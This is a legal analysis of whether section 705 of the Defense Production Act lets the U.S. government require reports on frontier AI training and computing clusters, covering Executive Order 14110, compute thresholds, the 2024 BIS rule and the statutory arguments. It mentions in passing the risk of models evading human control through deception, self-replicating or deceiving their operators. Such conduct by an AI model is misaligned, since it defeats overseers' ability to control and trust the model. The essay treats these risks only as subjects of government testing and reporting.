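# Can section 705 of the Defense Production Act be used to require reports on AI training?

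## What the government asked AI companies to report, and under what law

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States statute that lets the President direct, fund and question private industry for the national defense. Under section 705, the President can obtain information, reports and records from any person. Officials have mainly used this power to survey defense-related industries. In October 2023, President Joe Biden relied on the Act in an order that required companies to make ongoing reports about the most powerful AI models they were training and the largest computing clusters they held. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no known court decision addresses whether the reporting requirement was lawful. The question still matters because revoking the order did not repeal the statute.

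### The Defense Production Act in outline

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, after the Truman administration sought sweeping economic powers like those Congress had given the President in 1941 and 1942, which had since lapsed. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert on Biden's order by the law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts this history and notes that the Act once let the government fix wages and cap prices. Congress let those controls lapse long ago but has renewed the rest of the Act, 53 times by the firm's count.

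Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I lets the President require suppliers to fill government orders first and allocate scarce materials. Title III lets the government use subsidies and purchases to pay for capacity the market would not build by itself. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705 and the definition of "national defense", which reaches well beyond the military. Section 705's place among the general provisions leaves open whether its power to gather information stands alone or exists only to support the ordering and spending under Titles I and III. Several of the later arguments depend on which reading is right.

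Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, delegated the president's section 705 power to collect information to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS uses it for industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires to the firms in one industry about matters such as production, supply chains, finances and research.

### What section 4.2 required

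Most of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2(a) also affects private parties, because it gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on two groups of them.

One group was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, usable across a wide range of contexts, and containing at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological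 or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards that stopped users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

These companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about:

- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber security that protected the training process;
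- who owned and who possessed the model's weights (its trained parameters, which anyone holding a copy can use to run the model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behavior, and the steps the company had taken in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

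The second group was wider. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cloud provider with such a cluster would fall in this group even if it never trained a model of its own.

These requirements were all duties to report information to the government, though some summaries suggest they went further. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the order in one place as requiring companies to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights, and in another as requiring them to report on both. The second description is accurate. A company with poor security and no test results would have complied with section 4.2(a) by reporting those facts. Whether a duty to report can still amount to regulation in practice is a separate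 and serious question.

### Which part of the Act the order relied on

The order required the reports "in accordance with the Defense Production Act, as amended". It cited the Act as a whole, without naming section 705 or any other operative provision. A few paragraphs later, in section 4.2(c), which covers foreign customers of American cloud companies, Biden made a finding that invoked a declared national emergency over cyberattacks and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order made no such finding for the reports on domestic training and clusters, and cited only the Defense Production Act as authority for them.

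Readers inferred that the order relied on section 705 partly because it asked for "information, reports, or records", terms that also appear in section 705. Title I of the Act covers orders for goods and Title III covers money, so neither is an obvious basis for a reporting requirement. The order also gave the job to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already conducted surveys under section 705 and tells firms that receive its questionnaires that the section obliges them to answer. BIS confirmed the inference in September 2024, when its notice of a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) quoted section 705 and named it as the authority for collecting the information.

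Lawyers could quote the order's stated purpose both for and against its use of the DPA. Commerce was to secure and check the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", for purposes that included national defense and protecting critical infrastructure. "Continuous availability" is the language of industrial supply, the DPA's ordinary subject. "Safe" could mean safe enough for the armed forces to depend on, or safe for the public, and the second meaning is much harder to tie to the Act.

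### The thresholds and their arithmetic

The order used amounts of computation to decide who had to report, because no company can tell from the definition alone whether a model it has not yet trained will be dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, two interim thresholds applied, one for models and one for clusters. The model threshold counts the total arithmetic operations in a training run, while the cluster threshold measures how many operations a set of machines can perform each second. Heim and Koessler illustrate the relation with a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second and would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. Roughly 530,000 such chips, running at full speed for the same week, would reach the order's model threshold of 10^26 operations.

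For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut text), a common estimate of the total is 6 × N × D. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, which gives two operations. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters costs about twice as much, which gives four more. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about

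6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

and its developer would have had to report. The counting convention decides this case. BIS later proposed to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. Count the pair as one and the same run comes to 0.6 × 10^26, comfortably below the line.

The threshold was high for its time. According to Morrison Foerster, training GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the threshold. In September 2024 BIS thought the threshold still exceeded the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". But by Heim and Koessler's figures, the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer using a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about twenty months. The order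 set a much lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, 10^23 operations, which is about a third of what GPT-3 needed.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds like these as a first filter. Developers can estimate training computation before a run begins, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it rises with capability, though they concede that it is a crude proxy for risk. A threshold used this way only determines which companies the government should question. The order partly confused this filter with its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold, but the reporting duties applied only to dual-use foundation models. Morrison Foerster thought the drafters had probably assumed that every model above the threshold met the definition. The firm also expected some developers to build models and clusters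 just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below export-control limits.

A cluster met the interim threshold if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Nvidia's data sheet for its H100 chip lists 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, for 16-bit arithmetic, so it would take about 50,500 chips to reach that maximum. The data-sheet speed assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips certain multiplications by zero and so doubles its nominal speed. Without sparsity, it would take about 101,000 chips. The order did not mention sparsity, so an owner of 70,000 H100s could not have been sure whether the cluster met the threshold.

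The two thresholds are reasonably well matched. A cluster at the hardware threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, and at 40 percent the same job would take about 29 days. A cluster a fifth of the size could do it in 58 days at full speed, and its owner would not have to report the hardware, though the developer would still have to report the model.

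### From the first survey to the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later described the one-time survey as a pilot. On January 29, Boak (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was putting the mandate into effect. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that officials wanted to be sure a system was safe before its developer released it to the public. A challenger would quote that remark because it suits AI policy better than a statute for defense production.

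In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting duty permanent. It announced the rule on September 9 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), published the text two days later and took comments until October 11. The rule would have added a section 702.7 to the regulations on industrial base surveys. That placement fits how Commerce officials presented the rule, as a continuation of BIS's long history of surveying the defense industrial base.

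The rule would have worked quite differently from a survey. Companies would have had to notify BIS by email every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. A developer that decided in March to begin a reportable run in September would have had to notify BIS by April 15. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. If the company then had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

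The questions would have covered the three subjects in the order and a fourth, "other information" about the safety and reliability of the models or about activities or risks of concern to national security. BIS added the fourth itself, although its notice lists it among the things that section 4.2(a)(i) of the order "mandates". The draft also allowed BIS to ask about matters outside all four.

BIS also changed the cluster threshold. It raised the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have narrowed the reporting duty, and specified that the 10^20 figure was "without sparsity", which would have cleared up the doubt on that point. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. That could have widened the duty, since fast enough links between neighboring buildings might make several clusters count as one. The model threshold stayed at 10^26,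 and BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

The draft defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including the fine-tuning that follows the main run, but it did not specify whether a company should add up the computation used in successive runs on the same model. Heim and Koessler argue for counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation. The choice matters more for developers that rely more on later stages of training.

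BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or at least 333 hours per company. The law firm Steptoe noted to its clients that the rule would have let BIS collect data but not order companies to change anything. Steptoe added that companies might review their practices anyway, because their answers could shape later policy.

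### Revocation, and what became of the rule

The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The Federal Register lists the replacement policy, Executive Order 14179, under the heading of removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports, but Commerce's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposed rule at the "Final Rule Stage", as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows. An agenda entry does not commit an agency to act, and this one is poor evidence that anyone in the new administration wanted the rule. The rule had still not entered the regulations by July 20, 2026, when the part on industrial base surveys in the online code, eCFR's *Title 15*, ended at section 702.6, with no 702.7. It is unclear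 whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposal. The older survey regulations, including the requirement to comply, remained in place.

No court decision on the reporting requirement is known, but a company may have filed a complaint and then dropped it, which would be much harder to find than a ruling. Even if nobody sued, that would be little evidence of whether the requirement was legal, because companies had little reason to go to court over a questionnaire. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months and applied to a handful of firms, and many of the leading developers had already agreed to make some disclosures voluntarily.

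A judge faced with a new order of this kind would have no ruling on the old one to lean on, and would have to work through these checks:

1. Is section 705 in force, and do its words allow the demand?
2. Does frontier AI training fall within "national defense" as the Act defines it?
3. How far does the demand resemble the surveys for which the government has used section 705 in peacetime?
4. Do uses of the Act during and after the COVID-19 pandemic supply a precedent?
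5. Is the reporting duty really a form of regulation that Congress did not authorize? Courts look here for a nexus, meaning a connection between what the President orders and the purposes of the statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they also want clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.
6. Has the government made the order in the proper way, and how could a company fight it?

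## Whether section 705 is in force and what its words allow

Section 705 is a temporary power that was in force on December 7, 2026, four days before the Defense Production Act's next expiry date. An expiry date that close hardly affects a one-time survey, but it matters a good deal for a quarterly reporting duty, because companies need to know whether the law behind the duty will still exist when the next report is due.

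### The expiry date

The Act has had an end date since 1950. The current termination clause is section 717(a), printed in the U.S. Code under *Termination of chapter*. It ends Titles I, III and VII on the same date, except for four listed sections, which do not include section 705. In 2018 Congress renewed the Act until September 30, 2025, but it did not renew it again by that date.

Most of the government's powers under the Act stopped that day. According to Haynes Boone's client alert *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed the Act, though work under existing ones could continue. The lapse did not interrupt any AI reports because Trump had revoked the 2023 reporting requirement in January 2025. If BIS had finalized its proposed rule and kept it, companies' quarterly notices would have been due on October 15, 2025, during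 the lapse.

The lapse lasted about six weeks. The President signed the law that ended it on November 12, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the next extension. Congress has now set three end dates in under a year, after two renewals that lasted five and six years.

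| Law | Became law | New end date for the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for 2019 | August 13, 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension is in section 2004 of the September stopgap, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), which changes the Act's expiry date in section 717(a) from "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026". The House cleared the bill on September 1 by 370 votes to 48, and it became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff summary, *Division A*, describes the Act as extended for the duration of the stopgap. This is slightly imprecise, because stopgap funding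 ends early for any program that receives a full-year appropriation, while the Act's expiry date is fixed.

Officials kept using the Act after the extension. On October 8, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced plans for up to $150 million in Title III funding for American refineries.

Whether section 705 would remain in force after December 11 was still undecided. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on December 7 that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal, and that bills on government funding and military policy would probably appear that day. Either could carry an extension, since Congress has used both kinds of bill this way since 2025. Anyone checking later would need to look for new amendments as well as the printed Code, because an official copy dated April 2026 still gave September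 30, 2025, as the end date, wrongly suggesting that section 705 had already expired.

If the Act lapses in December 2026, Congress may also renew it late and backdate the renewal, as it has before. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other in 2025. Notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress also missed the deadlines of September 30, 1991, and March 1, 1992. It backdated the renewals that followed those two deadlines, and the one in August 1991, to the day the old term had ended. Even if Congress did so again, a company prosecuted for missing a report during the gap would have a good defense, because the Constitution forbids Congress to make conduct criminal after the fact.

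### Whether the power survives a lapse

Section 705 seems to provide for a lapse in the Act. The official text, printed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, gives the President the section's power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", where "this chapter" means the Act. Taken alone, the clause would keep section 705 in force until December 11, 2028, even if Congress did nothing more.

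Section 717(a), however, suggests that section 705 expires. It terminates Title VII, which contains section 705, except for three sections: 708, on voluntary agreements; 721, on reviews of foreign investment; and 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying orders under the Act. Congress added these exceptions in 1971, 1991 and 2003, respectively, and rewrote the whole subsection in 2009, but it did not add section 705 on any of those occasions. The Code's editors evidently think section 705 expires with the rest of the title, because their note beneath it cites section 717(a) for its termination.

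A judge would try to give both provisions some effect. The easiest way is to treat the two years as time to finish matters that arose before the Act ended. Under section 706, the end of the Act does not defeat a suit or prosecution over an earlier violation, and section 717(c) keeps existing contracts and commitments in force. The government might need records and testimony for those cases or contracts. On this reading, Commerce could demand documents in 2027 about a violation committed in 2026, but it could not start a new program of AI reports, because it would have very little of the Act left to administer.

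The government could answer that the two-year clause contains no such limit, and that Congress would have written "to complete pending matters" if it had wanted one. That argument is reasonable, but it would make the expiry date almost meaningless for section 705. Presidents would keep full power to question private industry for two years after any lapse of the Act, in support of programs that had ended.

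For a company with a standing duty to report, the answer would depend on when each report was due. Suppose a rule like BIS's 2024 draft were in force and the Act lapsed on December 11, 2026. The government could still pursue a company that had failed to send the notice due on October 15. The duty to send the next notice, due on January 15, 2027, would depend on the two-year clause alone. A cautious company might send that notice anyway and state in writing that it did not accept that it had to.

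The government could also rely on section 4818 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Data collection authority of President*, which grants the same powers as section 705 in almost the same words and does not expire with the Defense Production Act. However, it can be used only to administer certain chapters of Title 10. An order that relied on it would have to explain how AI training relates to those chapters. Biden's order did not mention section 4818.

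### How the power reached Commerce

Because section 705 names only the President, Commerce and BIS get their authority under it from the 2012 delegation in Executive Order 13603. Trump left that delegation in place when he revoked Executive Order 14110, so Commerce does not need a new presidential order to send AI companies a questionnaire.

The 2012 order is still in use. In September 2026 Trump amended it to let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a local news report. The report also mentions an earlier revision that year. There is no sign that the September change affects Commerce's power to collect information.

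A President can also give the same power to other departments. According to notes in the U.S. Code, orders in March 2020 delegated Title VII authority, which includes section 705, to the health and homeland security secretaries for the response to COVID-19. A President could therefore easily resolve an objection that the wrong department had asked the questions.

Commerce's own rules for section 705 surveys are in Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS proposed adding a new section to those rules for the quarterly reporting requirement, which suggests that it did not want to base a lasting obligation on rules written for questionnaires.

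### What the government may demand, and from whom

Much of the wording of section 705(a) favors the government. The President may question "any person", so a company need not hold a military contract or belong to a recognized defense industry. He may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so he can issue a general rule or send a letter to one firm. Officials may require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony.

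The 2023 reporting requirement applied "on an ongoing basis", whereas earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment. Bullock, in the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, rightly calls this unusual, but the wording of section 705 does not forbid it. Keeping records is a continuing activity, and Congress let the President require it by regulation, which is the ordinary way to make a lasting rule. Congress also did not limit "information" to past events, and a company's plan to begin a training run in six months is information it has now.

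The listed tools let the government gather information but not directly control what a company does. Officials may learn how a developer protects its model weights, but nothing in the list lets them order better security, a safety test or a delay in training. The 2023 requirement stayed within this limit, at least in form, because until official testing guidance existed it covered only results that companies already had. A rule that required every developer to report its score on a particular test would be harder to defend, because a company that had never run the test would have to run it to comply.

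Section 705(d) also bars officials from publishing a company's information if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Congress designed section 705 to inform the government, so it is poorly suited to an order meant mainly to let the public compare AI companies' safety records.

### One ground or two

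These tools can be used only for certain purposes. The first sentence of section 705(a) covers information that is "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, "to the enforcement or the administration of this chapter" and of the regulations and orders issued under it. Congress added a second sentence in December 2003, which provides that this authority "includes" obtaining information for industry studies. Those studies must assess "the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support the national defense.

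Lawyers can disagree about how the two sentences relate. If the second applies independently of the first, Commerce only has to show that AI reports contribute to a genuine industry study. If the second only illustrates the first, a challenger can argue that every demand must serve some other action under the Act, such as a priority order under Title I or a purchase under Title III, and that demanding a training report without such an action would be unlawful.

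The word "includes" favors the second view, because people ordinarily use it to introduce part of something already described. History also gives that view some support, since Bullock notes that BIS last assessed the American AI sector in 1994, nine years before Congress added the sentence. If BIS could already carry out such studies, the amendment probably confirmed an existing practice. On the other hand, Congress does not usually amend a statute without changing its effect. The new sentence also has its own purpose, and Congress did not repeat the words about enforcement and administration in it.

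The choice between these readings matters less than it first appears. If the second sentence is only an example, Congress has confirmed that a general study of an industry counts as administering the Act, even with no particular order or purchase in view, so the strict view fails. If the sentence stands alone, the government still needs an industry study, and that study must concern what American industry can do for the national defense. Neither reading lets officials collect whatever they would find useful to know about AI.

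#### Mehra's narrower reading

Mehra (2025), in the Mercatus Center brief *Executive Orders on AI*, makes the most developed case against the 2023 requirement. Mehra concedes that the language of section 705 is broad and would give the President significant discretion, but limits that discretion to the enforcement or administration of the Act. Mehra reads "administration" in light of the Act's main purpose, which Mehra takes to be making critical goods and services available for national defense. On this reading, the President may judge whether a report would help with that purpose but may not substitute another, such as making AI safer for consumers.

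This part of the argument is sound. The words "in his discretion" modify "necessary or appropriate", so they do not let the President decide for himself what counts as administering the Act.

Mehra applies the point less convincingly to the 2023 requirement. When quoting section 705, Mehra replaces the opening of the second sentence, including the word "includes", with an ellipsis and an added "and", so the reader cannot see that the relation between the two sentences is in doubt. Mehra then builds the argument on the first sentence and never asks whether AI reports could serve an industry study. Mehra also judges the reports by aims that Biden set out in the order's opening sections, such as preventing fraud and bias, protecting workers and labeling AI-generated content. Section 4.2 had its own narrower aim, the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

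Mehra also objects that AI is not in short supply, since the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. That would be a good reason not to subsidize AI under Title III, but officials use industry studies to find out whether supply is adequate, so it is a poor reason not to conduct one. Revenue is also a weak guide to defense supply, because an industry can sell a great deal to consumers while the armed forces depend on two or three suppliers whose security nobody in government has examined.

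Mehra accepts that the government can sometimes compel reports. The brief suggests that courts would probably defer to a President who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The dispute is therefore over the purpose of the reports.

#### The case for a wider reading

Bullock describes section 705 as a broad authority to collect information that furthers national defense interests, and thinks it could in theory justify many efforts to track AI hardware and training. That description omits that Congress tied the first ground for collecting information to administering the Act, a narrower purpose than national defense at large. Bullock includes this limit in a fuller account a paragraph later.

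A better argument for the wider reading starts from the Act's declaration of policy, which Mehra quotes. Under that policy, defense acquisition agencies are to use the Act to "ensure the adequacy of productive capacity and supply" in the domestic industrial base. Officials cannot do that without knowing how much capacity exists, who controls it and how easily an enemy could damage or steal it. On this view, preparing to use the Act is part of administering it, so Commerce can require reports before it has a priority order ready to sign.

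Bullock, for example, mentions proposals to use Title I priority orders to secure government access to cloud computing in a crisis, or to make chip companies fill government orders ahead of private ones. An official who had to issue such an order would want to know beforehand where the large computing clusters were and who was using them, because it would be too late to ask on the day of the crisis.

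The government should not defend the reports as necessary to administer Executive Order 14110. The first ground does extend to administering "orders issued thereunder", meaning orders under the Act, and officials could say that the executive order was one. But it was issued under the Act only if some provision of the Act authorized it. If that provision is section 705, the argument is circular and would allow the President to create a power to demand information simply by ordering companies to provide it.

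The most persuasive reading lies between Mehra's and Bullock's. Commerce has to explain how each report helps it assess or use American industry's capacity to support the national defense, but it does not need a pending order or purchase. The 2023 requirement would then have had stronger legal support for some of its questions than for others.

The location and total power of a computing cluster are facts about industrial capacity, much like the output of a steel mill. Questions about current and planned training runs are nearly as easy to justify, since the runs indicate what companies will soon be able to supply. Questions about the security of model weights are harder to justify, because a stolen model still works for its owner and so theft does not reduce supply. But a developer that cannot keep its best model away from a foreign government is a poor supplier to the armed forces, so Commerce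 could reasonably want to know how well the weights are protected.

Red-team results are the hardest to fit under section 705. A finding that a model would help a novice make a pathogen concerns a product's danger to the public more than the capacity of the industry that made it. The government could argue that it needs to know how its suppliers' models behave before it relies on them. That argument works for a test of whether a model deceives its operators, but less well for the pathogen test, where the government would have to show that protecting the public from the product is itself part of national defense as the Act defines it.

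### The two built-in conditions

Congress also told the President to issue regulations ensuring that officials use section 705 only after a "competent authority" has defined the "scope and purpose" of the inquiry, and only if "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency". Both conditions apply to "the authority of this subsection", which covers industry studies as well as the first ground, so the government cannot avoid them by calling its demand a study.

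An ordinary survey easily meets the condition about scope and purpose, because a BIS official decides its purpose and the printed questions set its limits. A standing duty to report fits less easily, because the phrase "investigation, inspection, or inquiry to be made" suggests a single exercise with a beginning and an end. But Congress set no time limit, and an agency can define the scope of a recurring inquiry as clearly as that of a single one.

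One sentence in BIS's 2024 draft let the agency ask about matters outside the listed subjects. A company could fairly object that an inquiry has no defined scope if BIS can change its limits at any time. BIS could have reduced the problem by deleting that sentence or by defining the scope each time it sent out a set of questions.

The condition about existing data covers only data held by agencies, so a developer could not refuse to answer merely because it had already published the same test results on its website or given them to a customer. The existing data must also be adequate and authoritative, so the government could still demand full disclosures if an agency held only a few voluntary, unchecked ones.

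The phrase "or other responsible agency" may give companies a stronger argument in future, because it appears to include agencies outside the federal government. If a state agency already collected detailed reports on the same training runs, a company could argue that Commerce had to try that agency first. Commerce would probably reply that the state's reports had a different purpose and left out what defense planners needed. Whether that reply succeeded would depend on how closely the two sets of questions matched, so Commerce has reason to compare them before sending its own.

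### Whether the President must first declare an emergency

Some critics of the 2023 requirement objected that AI did not present a national emergency. Bullock considers this objection legally dubious, and the statute supports that judgment.

Section 705 does not require the President to declare or find an emergency. The power exists while the Act is in effect. Congress did write an emergency condition into section 710, in the same title, which lets agencies train a reserve of outside executives to serve in government "during periods of national defense emergency" (as quoted by Bullock). The lack of a similar phrase in section 705 is therefore unlikely to be an oversight.

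The Act's provisions on supply also suggest that section 705 applies in peacetime. Mehra quotes language about making critical components and technology available for defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Congress listed peacetime and emergency as separate conditions and provided for both. The phrase is in section 107, in Title I, so it does not directly define the power to collect information. But section 705 exists partly to help officials administer the rest of the Act, and if they must do that in peacetime, they must be able to collect information then too.

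The objection persists because the Act began as a wartime measure. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, describes it as a tool designed to support the defense industrial base in times of emergency, and traces how it became a framework that Congress repeatedly renews for an ever wider range of needs. Congress made that change by amending the Act, so a judge would have no good reason to restore a wartime limit that the statute does not contain.

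Mehra makes a more serious version of the complaint, arguing that earlier Presidents used the Act for active crises or for foreseeable emergencies directly linked to national defense, while Biden used it against dangers from AI that had not yet appeared. Formally declaring an emergency would not answer this complaint, because Mehra's concern is how closely the danger is linked to national defense. The claim that the dangers were speculative carries less weight against section 705 than against other parts of the Act. Ordering a factory to change its production wastes the factory's time, and perhaps its customers' money, if the danger never arrives, but asking about a possible danger may be the only way to learn whether it is real.

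Bullock rejects the objection that section 705 applies only in an emergency, but still considers such an aggressive peacetime use historically unusual and sees a risk of executive overreach. A court could agree that the President needs no emergency and still ask why officials had so seldom used the power this way if it reaches this far.

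## Whether frontier AI training falls within "national defense"

Both grounds for collecting information under section 705 depend on the term "national defense", which Congress defined in section 702(14) of the Act. Congress has widened the definition at least four times since 1950. Like steel, microchips and vaccines, AI is not mentioned in the definition.

Section 705 could apply to a training run that is not itself a defense program. BIS could survey a steel mill that sells mostly to carmakers, for example, because military programs use steel. To require reports on AI training, the government would have to identify a program covered by the definition of "national defense" and explain what the officials responsible for that program need to learn from AI developers.

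### The definition and how it grew

The definition, which FindLaw prints in full, has two sentences. The first covers programs for:

- military and energy production or construction;
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign countries;
- homeland security;
- stockpiling;
- space.

The definition also covers "any directly related activity". Its second sentence adds emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act (the main federal law on disaster relief) and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

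Congress started with something much narrower:

| Year | What Congress covered or added | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Military and atomic energy operations | Weapons and strategic goods during the Korean War |
| 1980 | Energy production | Fuel supplies, after the energy crisis of the 1970s |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act | Natural disasters and other events that cause national emergencies |
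| 2003 | Critical infrastructure protection and restoration | Terrorist attacks on telecommunications, banks, transport and power grids |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign countries | Programs against terrorism at home, and help with other countries' vital systems |

Mehra recounts most of this history, and the Congressional Research Service's overview *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) identifies the laws that made the changes on disasters and infrastructure. The 2009 amendments matter for AI because they made homeland security a separate item in the definition of "national defense", as notes in the U.S. Code show, though Mehra calls these amendments relatively minor.

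Energy is the most useful precedent for the government. President Gerald Ford used the Act to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and President Jimmy Carter used it to fund research into synthetic fuels, before Congress added energy production to the definition. A challenger could respond that Congress amended the definition when the country came to depend on something new, and has never done so for AI. But the additions mostly name purposes, such as preparing for disasters, and the definition can cover a new technology that serves a purpose already listed.

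Three of the terms are defined separately. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, physical or "cyber-based", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, including the national economy and public health or safety. The U.S. Code defines homeland security by example, starting with efforts to prevent terrorism. In Mehra's summary of the Stafford Act, emergency preparedness means preparing for, reducing, responding to and recovering from the effects of a "hazard" on civilians. A hazard can be a natural disaster or "an accidental or man-caused event".

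### Military programs that use AI

BIS relied mainly on military uses when it proposed its rule in 2024. Its Federal Register notice began with three industries that already used AI models. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used the models to improve accuracy and maneuverability, makers of satellites and radar used them to separate signals from noise, and makers of cybersecurity software used them to detect attacks faster. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products. Foreign industries and governments were already trying to build such models into their defenses, so American manufacturers would have to do the same to stay competitive.

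BIS concluded that the government needed to know:

- how many American companies were developing these models, planned to develop them or had the hardware to do so, so that officials could decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model;
- how developers had trained and tested their models for reliability, because an unpredictable model in military equipment could injure or kill people;
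- how developers protected their models from attackers who might disable or manipulate them;
- which dangerous abilities developers had found, so that officials could prepare the defense industry for enemies who used such models.

Any careful customer would ask a supplier these questions about capacity, reliability and security. BIS's point about security is better than an argument from theft alone, because a model that an attacker has secretly altered is a defective product.

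BIS's evidence for these military uses was weaker than its reasoning. It cited six sources for its examples, all companies' own publications, including an announcement by the defense company Shield AI that its AI had piloted a Kratos jet drone. The examples also concerned AI models already in use, and BIS said only that foundation models "could" do better. A challenger would ask why a drone's autopilot justifies questions about a general-purpose model trained with 10^26 operations.

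To answer that, the government would need to name defense programs that use large general models, or have firm plans to, and explain why the reporting threshold picks out the models those programs need. It would not have to argue that AI can be a defense supply, since Mehra concedes this by suggesting that the President could lawfully use the Act to fund autonomous weapons and AI tools for battlefield decisions.

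The question about dangerous abilities is harder to justify this way. BIS argued that the answers would show whether the defense industrial base needed investment to counteract those abilities. That argument could work if officials linked the abilities to specific industrial needs. For instance, if a model could help someone make a pathogen, officials might want to know whether American manufacturers could supply enough vaccines or protective equipment. BIS gave no such example.

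BIS also quoted only the first sentence of the definition. The second sentence, on emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, supports questions about dangerous abilities much more directly. Courts generally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when making it, so a future notice should quote and rely on both sentences.

### Protecting critical infrastructure

The government might argue that frontier models, and the clusters that train them, are themselves critical infrastructure. Mehra rejects this argument because the Act's history and structure point to supply constraints and tangible needs. A simpler reason for doubt is that nobody yet depends on a model that is still in training, so its loss could hardly have a debilitating impact on the country. A large cloud data center that also ran systems for hospitals and banks might qualify, but because of those customers rather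 than AI training.

A better argument is that power grids, banks and telephone networks need protection from attackers who use AI. According to Mehra, Congress was thinking mainly of terrorism when it added critical infrastructure to the definition of "national defense". But the definition includes cyber systems, and it applies no matter who attacks or what tools they use. Mehra also accepts that people now probably understand national security to include defending power grids and communication networks against cyberattacks.

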